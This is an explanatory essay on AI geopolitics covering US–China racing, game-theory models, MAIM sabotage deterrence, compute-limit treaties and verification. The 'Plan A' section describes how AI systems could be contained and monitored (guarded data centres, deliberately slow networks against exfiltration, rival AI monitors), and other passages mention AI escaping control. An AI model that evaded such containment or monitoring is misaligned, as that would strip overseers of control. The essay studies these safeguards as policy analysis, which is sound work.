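The case for racing is weaker if the other side isn't trying to win. Rendall and colleagues find that China has not imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have better access to information than most people and a financial interest in the policies they recommend.

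Anthropic sees China as a much more determined competitor. It notes that the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that its armed forces use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. This is good evidence that China wants advanced AI for its economy and military, but weaker evidence that it is racing to superintelligence, because a government can pursue those aims by using existing models in factories and weapons.

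Aschenbrenner could reply that he never claimed China was already racing. He predicted that it would mobilise once the power of AI became obvious, and a government that waited for proof might react too late. But a government can also continue a race after the reason for it has gone. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely for fear that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, and continued it after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one.

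### When racing is the best reply

Game theory can help show how much a country's decision to race depends on what its rival does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, model two countries that must each choose between developing AGI cautiously and racing. Neither knows the other's choice, and one of them is certain to develop AGI first. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A country that races against a cautious one is more likely to win, but if either races, both face an added risk of catastrophe.

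For example, suppose that coming first is worth 100 points and coming second 20, and that a country racing alone wins 75% of the time. The lone racer can expect 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80 points, while its cautious rival can expect 40. Two countries that make the same choice can expect 60 each. Now suppose that racing also brings a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would take 100 points from each country. This lowers each country's expected score by 10 points whenever either one races. In each pair below, country A's result comes first.

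| 10% risk | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **A races** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Country A does better by racing whatever B does. If B is cautious, A gets 70 by racing instead of 60, and if B races, A gets 50 by racing instead of 30. The same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 50, although each would get 60 if both were cautious.

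If the chance of catastrophe is 30%, the results change:

| 30% risk | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

A country that expects its rival to be cautious should now be cautious too, because racing would give it only 50. This makes joint caution stable. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, because racing would give it 30 and caution only 10. Two countries that distrust each other could therefore keep racing even though neither wants to.

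In general, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Here A and B are the values of coming first and second, x is a cautious country's chance of beating a racer, and c is the expected cost of catastrophe. In the example, racing stops being the better choice when c reaches 0.25 × 80 = 20, or a 20% risk.

The risk of catastrophe needed to make a mutual pause stable could be much lower. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, compares building superintelligence with a world in which nobody builds it. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough, because a 90% chance of gaining 1 only balances a 10% chance of losing 9.

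*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, models the United States and China as countries that can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in the basic game both choose sabotage. The incentives to compete become stronger when Root adds repeated rounds of play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, or "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs. Cooperation becomes possible under some conditions once the model includes risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse and misalignment.

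Repeated play can make matters worse, but it can also support cooperation, since players who expect to meet again can punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to support when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and caution brings large benefits in the meantime. But AGI ends the game in their model, so the threat of later punishment weakens as AGI gets closer. An intelligence explosion could therefore make cooperation harder just as it became more urgent.

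The results of these models depend on their assumptions. The tables, for example, assume that both countries agree on the risk. If the United States believed the risk was 10% and China believed it was 30%, the United States would race whatever China did, and China's best reply would be to race as well.

### One-sided restraint

In both tables, a country does worst when it is cautious while its rival races. This is the main reply to critics of racing. If only the United States slowed down, China could take the lead, and the world would still face the danger of a Chinese system escaping control.

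This reasoning can lead both sides into a race with a negative expected value, a problem that Tan also studies in *The Suicide Region*. In the example, with a 70% risk of catastrophe, each country can expect −10 if both race. But a country that stayed cautious while the other raced could expect −30, so neither would want to stop alone.

The model assumes, however, that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If one racer created a 30% risk and two created a 55% risk, a country whose rival was racing would get a payoff of 10 from caution and only 5 from racing too, so restraint would be its best choice. The argument against one-sided restraint therefore depends partly on how much a second racer would add to the risk, which nobody has measured.

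Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that most people who call for a pause want one that also binds China. It estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates propose would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, while the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. The estimate does not cover a long one-sided pause during an intelligence explosion, when even a few months could matter a great deal.

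Some safety work might hardly reduce the leader's advantage. Rendall and colleagues note that no country benefits if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI methods may be harder to share safely, because some also make systems more useful. For example, training on human ratings made chatbots less likely to produce harmful answers, but also much better at following instructions.

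## The case for deterring a rival's attempt to break ahead

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China accepts an American victory. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that China would sabotage the American project before it could win, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. They propose using this threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

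The strategy has two other parts. Terrorists and other rogue actors may not respond to threats, so states would keep AI chips and dangerous capabilities from them. States would also continue to compete for economic and military strength, but without trying to dominate everyone else.

The authors reject three simpler approaches. They argue that a hands-off policy would help terrorists obtain weapons. A voluntary moratorium would collapse because armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger the pause and nobody could check that a rival had stopped. A new Manhattan Project would be easy for satellites to spot and would invite an attack.

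### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The authors call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A state considers a project that could give it sole control of superintelligence.
2. If the project succeeds, the state could dominate its rivals. If the state loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger.
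3. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it finishes, whichever outcome they expect.
4. The state foresees this and doesn't start.

Even a country that trusted the state's intentions would have a reason to intervene, because the state might lose control of its AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that allies would also have good cause for alarm.

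Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter "intelligence recursion", by which they mean AI research that AI systems carry out entirely on their own. They think that starting this at full speed with existing safeguards would probably lead to loss of control.

"Superintelligence Strategy" presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a description of the present as well as a proposal, since AI projects are already easy to damage. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also interfere during construction.

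Possible responses range from spying and covert interference to open cyber attacks and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI. On this view, physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and the standoff would be temporary, giving states time to set up inspections and find a safer way to develop advanced AI.

### Seeing a dangerous project in time

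Deterrence of this kind fails if a state can finish its project before anyone notices. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the MAIM proposal understates how hard reliable observation is. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies can see inside most AI companies because security there is lax. States could later add formal inspections. An AI system could examine a company's code on site and report only whether the company is following the rules, so that no human inspector learns its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this approach as speculative but increasingly plausible.

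Spying could become harder just as an intelligence explosion began, because a company whose AI systems do most of the research has fewer employees for a foreign agency to recruit. The proposed deterrence strategy also calls for companies to protect their models from thieves, but better security would keep out some of the spies on whom deterrence depends.

Mistaken warnings are also a danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has secretly begun a recursion. Suppose also that an intelligence service detects a real one 90% of the time, but raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where there is none. In 1,000 such cases, it would give 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

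Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead states to escalate too early, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They are partly right, since governments would spy on each other and worry even without MAIM. However, a government that has publicly committed to sabotage would find a false warning harder to ignore.

### Agreeing where the line is

States also need some shared idea of what would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, and distinguish it from research in which AI only assists people. But companies are moving gradually from assisted to autonomous research, as Anthropic's figures on its own research show, so it is hard to say when a rival should act.

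Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems to want to test the threshold. A precise line can even be a disadvantage because an opponent can safely go right up to it, as Karl Mueller points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

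The comparison with cyber attacks has a weakness. Everyone would recognise a nationwide blackout as serious, but outsiders might not notice the step from research heavily assisted by AI to research that AI does autonomously, and the developer might deny having taken it.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, a state could use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. This would work only if the rival recognised the sabotage as a warning. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so engineers might mistake covert sabotage for a software fault and start again.

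David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that an intelligence explosion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, it takes months to years. If it proved too fast, they would set red lines earlier, with wider safety margins. But earlier red lines would also cover more research that states want for ordinary purposes, so states would be less willing to accept them.

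### Doing enough damage without starting a war

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts the threat is credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the industry much more fragile, with enormous data centres and supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

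They may be describing different tasks. Disrupting one giant project is much easier than crippling a country's whole AI industry. But if research could move from a damaged data centre to others, disrupting one project wouldn't be enough. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American industry already make it difficult to attack effectively.

Better defences could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) favours deterrence over racing because deterrence would slow both sides down. But it warns that AI could improve monitoring so much that covert sabotage stopped working. If cyber attacks failed as well, states could threaten only missile strikes.

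Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep a response limited. States would discuss in advance how serious they considered different actions, improve their non-physical options, and build large data centres away from cities. They would also agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

Even so, the state under attack might retaliate. It could threaten to damage the attacker's AI programme in return, but Mueller notes that a state losing the race might welcome an exchange in which it "trades its rook for an opponent's queen". The leading state would have to threaten something worse, which makes escalation more likely. If the attack was covert, it might not know whom to threaten. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so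 intensely that it could easily misread what it sees.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage can buy time but can also push a programme into secrecy. Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq put more resources into a secret weapons programme. Such secrecy would be especially harmful to a strategy that depends on monitoring a rival's programme.

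### How far the nuclear comparison holds

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence in that both depend on mutual vulnerability. In most other respects they differ.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Act to deter** | A nuclear attack | A project that could give one state sole control of superintelligence |
| **Response** | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
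| **Warning** | Missile launches that satellites and radar can detect | Research that may look like ordinary business |
| **Cost to the offender** | Destruction of its cities | Loss or delay of the project |
| **Source of stability** | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that can't survive one |
| **Need to identify the attacker** | Yes, to know whom to punish | No, because anonymous sabotage still stops the project |

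Mazarr argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides constantly threaten to strike first, a difference he considers fatal. In security scholars' terms, MAIM is a threat of preventive attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja say they drew the nuclear parallel to help explain MAIM, which doesn't depend on it. They think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer parallel. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney objected that retaliation would be unreliable and attackers hard to identify. The Iranian comparison helps Hendrycks and Khoja answer them, because a state can disable a project without retaliating against anyone or revealing that it was responsible.

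But the threat of sabotage may not deter a state if all it can lose is the project. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well try. Suppose trying uses up 10 points, success is worth 100, and not trying is worth nothing. If rivals stop the project with probability q, a state that tries can expect 100 × (1 − q) − 10 points, so it should try unless q is above 90%. If rivals had only an even chance of stopping the project, deterring the state would require them to add a punishment of more than 80 points whenever they succeeded, which could start a war.

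Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. Rivals could also make their threats depend on which methods the state used, giving it a reason to avoid the riskiest ones, such as fully automating AI research. And if it pressed on despite repeated warnings, others would learn more about its intentions. This is a more modest claim than the original one, that no state would dare to try to break ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues last revised their paper in April 2025, and much of the work since then has come from critics.

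In his contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would give a country little power to coerce a well-prepared nuclear state, which could still threaten nuclear retaliation. If so, states would have less reason to take extreme measures against a rival's AI programme. Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct.

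### Keeping chips from rogue actors

A threat to disable data centres would not have deterred the terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo, because it had none. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to limit what such groups can do, whatever their intentions. They compare this to how rival nuclear powers cooperated to keep bomb material away from terrorists.

Under the proposal, governments would track advanced AI chips and prevent smuggling. Companies would protect their trained models and research secrets from theft. Developers would build in safeguards that make their systems difficult to use for making weapons.

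Chips are a good target for controls because they are physical objects that few factories can make, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. The paper also argues that chip controls would support deterrence between states. If only a few governments and companies had enough compute for a recursion, rivals would have fewer projects to watch and less reason to fear that a reckless group would start one.

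Hendrycks and Khoja include location verification, a way to track chips, among possible inspection measures. A trusted server can send a chip a coded message and time the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because even light couldn't travel further and back in that time. Using several servers could narrow the area and might reveal that someone had moved the chip abroad.

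Chip controls are harder to sustain than controls on uranium or plutonium, because AI chips have a vast civilian market. They also become less effective as software improves. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a dangerous task every eight months, a task that took 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in two years. An intelligence explosion could compress those two years of progress into a few months. Chip controls also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

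The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, mainly to slow China's military progress. Controls against terrorists would work much better with China's help, since it makes chips and releases many open-weight models. But China has less reason to help enforce chip controls if it sees them as an attempt to hold it back.

### Competing without a bid for dominance

The third part of the strategy concerns ordinary national strength. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their own AI chips and drones and to set legal rules for AI agents. Domestic chip factories would leave the United States less exposed if a war or blockade cut off supplies from Taiwan.

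Mazarr describes this part as making sure that no one else reaches superintelligence first. That goal would contradict the rest of the strategy, in which rivals would sabotage an attempt to get there first. The measures are more limited than that, but his reading shows how easily a rival could misunderstand them. Chips that serve hospitals and banks can also train a system meant to dominate other countries.

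Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable, and inspections intrusive enough to separate them could expose commercial and military secrets. This is a problem for any AI treaty and for a state deciding whether to sabotage a rival's new data centre.

### Restraint, assurance and resilience

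Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The strategy also involves closely monitoring foreign AI progress, investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and protecting against AI-related attacks and accidents. He considers protection the most important part. Some of it would apply to the AI industry itself, for example by spreading out data centres, hiding some facilities and keeping spare capacity.

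Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, since an attack that would achieve little is less tempting. An older idea is to punish attacks on AI infrastructure rather than threaten to carry them out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that credible threats of retaliation could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully.

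These proposals conflict with MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. Mueller recommends combining different kinds of deterrence where possible, but recognises that a state can't both protect its AI industry as fully as possible and leave it exposed to reassure others.

The better approach depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, with large gains in some fields and little change in others, so no country would gain complete dominance at any single moment. In that case, threatening sabotage would risk war for little benefit. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, in which case a rival's promise of good behaviour would offer little reassurance.

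Mazarr's proposal also does less to address loss of control. It includes work on alignment, but a data centre that can survive an attack protects a reckless project as well as a careful one. If one country were about to release a system it couldn't control, others that had promised not to interfere would have only persuasion and their own defences.

Reassurance addresses a fear that sabotage can't remove. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" to mean the possibility that the United States might use a decisive AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. Foreign governments may worry about this even if the technology never makes it possible. Mazarr therefore recommends that the United States show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities, as well as make promises.

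Mazarr finds that Chinese experts have so far seen the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden strategic defeat, though this may be changing. Gunitsky (2026) notes in *We're all going to die?* that in September China's state security minister described American AI as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. But the minister was concerned about infrastructure, not an American monopoly on superintelligence, so the warning doesn't show that China is considering preventive sabotage.

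Some measures would help under either approach. Mueller recommends better methods for tracing covert attacks, talks between Washington and Beijing about shared risks, and more caution in official claims about the military power of AGI. He admits that the last would be hard, because AI companies have a financial incentive to make such claims and get more attention than the government does.

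## The case for agreed limits on AI development

People who favour agreed limits want the leading countries to limit the pace of AI development together and to check that everyone keeps to the limits. They think countries can't protect themselves separately, whether by racing or by sabotage, because a fast transition to superintelligence would endanger everyone, and a state or company that slowed down alone would be overtaken.

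Supporters disagree about how strict the limits should be. Some want a halt on training AI systems above a certain size until researchers know how to make them safe. Others want a managed slowdown, in which AI keeps improving under a ceiling that governments raise in steps.

### What one country can do alone

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up within a couple of years.

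A country acting alone can still try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince others that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. For example, it could make a public promise, so that breaking it would damage America's reputation. Political scientists call this "tying hands".

Such promises might not survive a large shift in power. A government that planned to dominate others could promise restraint, then break its promise once it had an overwhelming advantage and no longer cared about its reputation. Even sincere leaders could change their minds or lose office. A stronger measure, which the paper calls a foreclosure guarantee, makes domination difficult or impossible even for a government that wants it. But some of the most effective measures depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

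Promises could still help, because a rival doesn't need complete reassurance. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then threaten China's survival. Multiplied together, these give a 10% risk to China's survival. If American restraint halved the last figure, the risk would fall to 5%, which might be too low to justify a preventive attack. However, a promise about how to use superintelligence doesn't reduce the risk that a country loses control of it while building it.

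### A halt above a threshold

For several years, campaigners have called for a halt. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium, partly modelled on the treaties that limit nuclear and chemical weapons. ControlAI, a British campaign group, lobbies lawmakers to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

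Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, have written a full draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. Its rules would depend on how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer used to train a system:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** training is banned.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** the coalition must approve and monitor the training.
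- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** anyone may train a system freely.

The ban would start at one hundredth of the threshold in California's law on frontier AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the ban's threshold, so the ban would prohibit training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set their threshold low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

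Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group that stayed within the limit couldn't easily break the training ban.

Like export controls, these limits would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in five years. A system that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take about 4 × 10^21, which is below the coalition's lowest monitoring threshold.

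The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI systems more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. Developers of narrower applications, such as self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to sustain a long halt.

The halt could last for decades. Governments might lift it once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked. If a country refused to join and tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions. It could then sabotage the project, so the agreement would still rest partly on that threat.

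Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control who could run it as well as who could train new ones, which would require much more intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and suggest building up to it through smaller steps.

### A managed slowdown

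The most detailed plan for a slowdown is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario, called Plan A, describes what the group thinks governments should do, though the group doesn't expect them to do it.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains why the group doesn't want an indefinite halt. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. An indefinite halt would also give secret projects more time to make progress. The group therefore wants to use the time an agreement provides to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.

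The scenario runs as follows:

- **2029:** The United States and China agree to stop racing. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.
- **Early 2030s:** Companies train more capable systems, but only up to a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time.
- **Mid-2030s:** Development pauses when AI reaches about the level of the most brilliant people. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment and other problems.
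- **About 2040:** Governments conclude that their AI systems are fully aligned, and development of superintelligence begins.

To prevent cheating, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of AI chips. This is possible because only a few companies design the chips and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors from both countries would work in the factories. Governments would use sales records to trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where the other country's inspectors could see how the chips were being used. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

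Companies would also have to make all their AI research public. This would show governments what foreign developers were doing and prevent any company from building a secret lead. The AI Futures Project fears that in a race, a handful of people could control the world's only superintelligent systems for several months. In Plan A, dozens of companies in different countries advance together, and anyone can use the systems they produce. However, a secret project could also use the published research methods.

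The plan is also designed so that nobody would gain by leaving the deal. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built under it, an arrangement the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Rivals could hold switches that disable each other's chips. They could also build the data centres in third countries, so that destroying them wouldn't mean attacking the other's territory.

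During the pause, safety would depend mainly on containment. Guards would search everyone leaving a data centre, and the centre's network connection would be so slow that copying a system out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. The group thinks these measures could contain a system as clever as the best human experts, but not a superintelligence, so the pause is timed to come before superintelligence is built.

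Economic growth could create a new race even if nobody cheated. If one economy grew by 150% a year and another by 100%, the ratio of the first's size to the second's would increase about ninefold in ten years. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven industrial growth to special zones that all participating countries can monitor.

The last step is especially risky. Before superintelligence arrives, governments give aligned AI systems final control over things like nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. An AI system could then refuse a launch order from someone who had seized power in a coup. But if the governments were wrong about its alignment, they would have given control of nuclear weapons to the kind of system they most feared.

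The plan may also be hard to negotiate. China might accept it, because China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would find the deal unacceptable for the same reason, since it would give Chinese companies American algorithms and time to catch up. But a deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. Inspections would not settle this disagreement over which country the terms should favour, because they can only show whether a country is obeying the terms.

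Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan lacks procedures for making decisions. This omission matters most for the capability ceiling. If American officials thought a new system was safe and Chinese officials did not, the two governments would need some way to decide whether to raise the ceiling.

### Agreement between companies

Some of the companies that would have to slow down now say they want the option to do so. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report, *When AI builds itself*, on the prospect of AI systems designing their own successors. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company said the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and society can keep up.

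Anthropic would support an actual pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, with rules on what would start or end the pause and who would oversee it. According to the newspaper Dawn, the company said that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), Gordon Goldstein describes Anthropic's position as a proposal for arms control among AI developers. He agrees with Anthropic's warning but thinks the company understates how hard such control would be.

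Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the World Economic Forum that he would prefer a slower timeline, but that it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries (quoted by tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*). Anthropic also supports tighter chip controls to widen America's lead over China. Chinese developers would find a pause less attractive if it froze a wider lead, and Anthropic makes their participation a condition of pausing.

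On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

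Competition law is another obstacle. If rival companies agree to hold back their products, customers may have fewer choices and pay more, so American antitrust law prohibits many such agreements. A joint pause could expose the companies to lawsuits, and their lawyers might advise executives not to discuss one.

Governments could largely avoid this problem by imposing the limits themselves, since companies can obey a legal order without first reaching an agreement with their competitors. American officials have shown that they can act quickly. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). However, it is much easier to see whether a company has stopped selling a model than whether it has stopped doing research.

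### How inspectors could check

A government that agreed to limits would want evidence that its rivals were obeying them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) examines how states could check activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Each state would declare its large data centres and what work was being done in them. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declared work was accurately described and within the rules, and that there was no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

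They identify six layers of verification, each of which could in principle provide separate evidence on all these points.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in AI chips** | Chips produce signed records of the programs they run | Some exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
| **Network taps** | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
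| **Physical sensors** | Meters record power use and other signs of activity | Needs more research and equipment |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Employees report violations | Ready to set up |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question employees | Ready to set up |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

Sensors could reveal a false declaration without showing inspectors the company's code. Suppose a company says its chips spent 100 days training a model, but a model of that size should have taken only 60. If the power meters show heavy use throughout, inspectors would ask what the chips were doing for the other 40 days. Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen parts of the training on computers they trust and check whether the results match.

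Features inside the chips would give the clearest view, but they have a poor security record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies in 2024. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing just 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also each have to trust chips that the other might have designed.

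Using several layers of verification would make cheating riskier. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. But the layers may not be independent, because a state that used only a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and foreign spies at once.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, address another difficulty, which is that governments and companies won't show their most valuable secrets to a rival. They propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. It would work like this:

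1. Equipment in a country's own data centres makes a digital fingerprint of the code, data and models that the chips use. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents.
2. The country later sends the encrypted material to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the fingerprint, then test whether it follows the rules.
4. The other country learns the result of the test but never sees the material.

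The fingerprints could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices attached to the network. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might produce such devices within several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take years to become common. They conclude that nobody can yet verify compliance with detailed rules on what data centres compute, but that this would be possible after five years of serious effort. They are much less optimistic about verifying limits on AI in weapons, because armed forces are reluctant to let rivals inspect their weapons.

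Plan A relies on having monitoring equipment ready sooner, in one to two years. One priority is equipment that would let existing data centres run AI models but prevent them from training new ones. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports that parts of this work are in progress. None of these systems has been tested against a government determined to cheat, so estimates of how long they will take are uncertain.

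### Why software research is hardest to detect

A software-driven explosion would be especially hard to monitor, because it needs no new chips or data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so a group could do much of this research without breaking the chip limit.

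Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track and control AI chips, leaves out consumer chips. Harack and colleagues warn that the best consumer chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Governments could include them, but would then have to monitor gaming equipment owned by millions of people.

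Small experiments wouldn't be enough for a secret group to find out which of its ideas mattered, however. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, and the benefit of some of the most important advances depends on the size of the system. The group would therefore need many more chips. It might try to use a large data centre that inspectors were already monitoring, but the inspectors could examine the training code there for unfamiliar methods.

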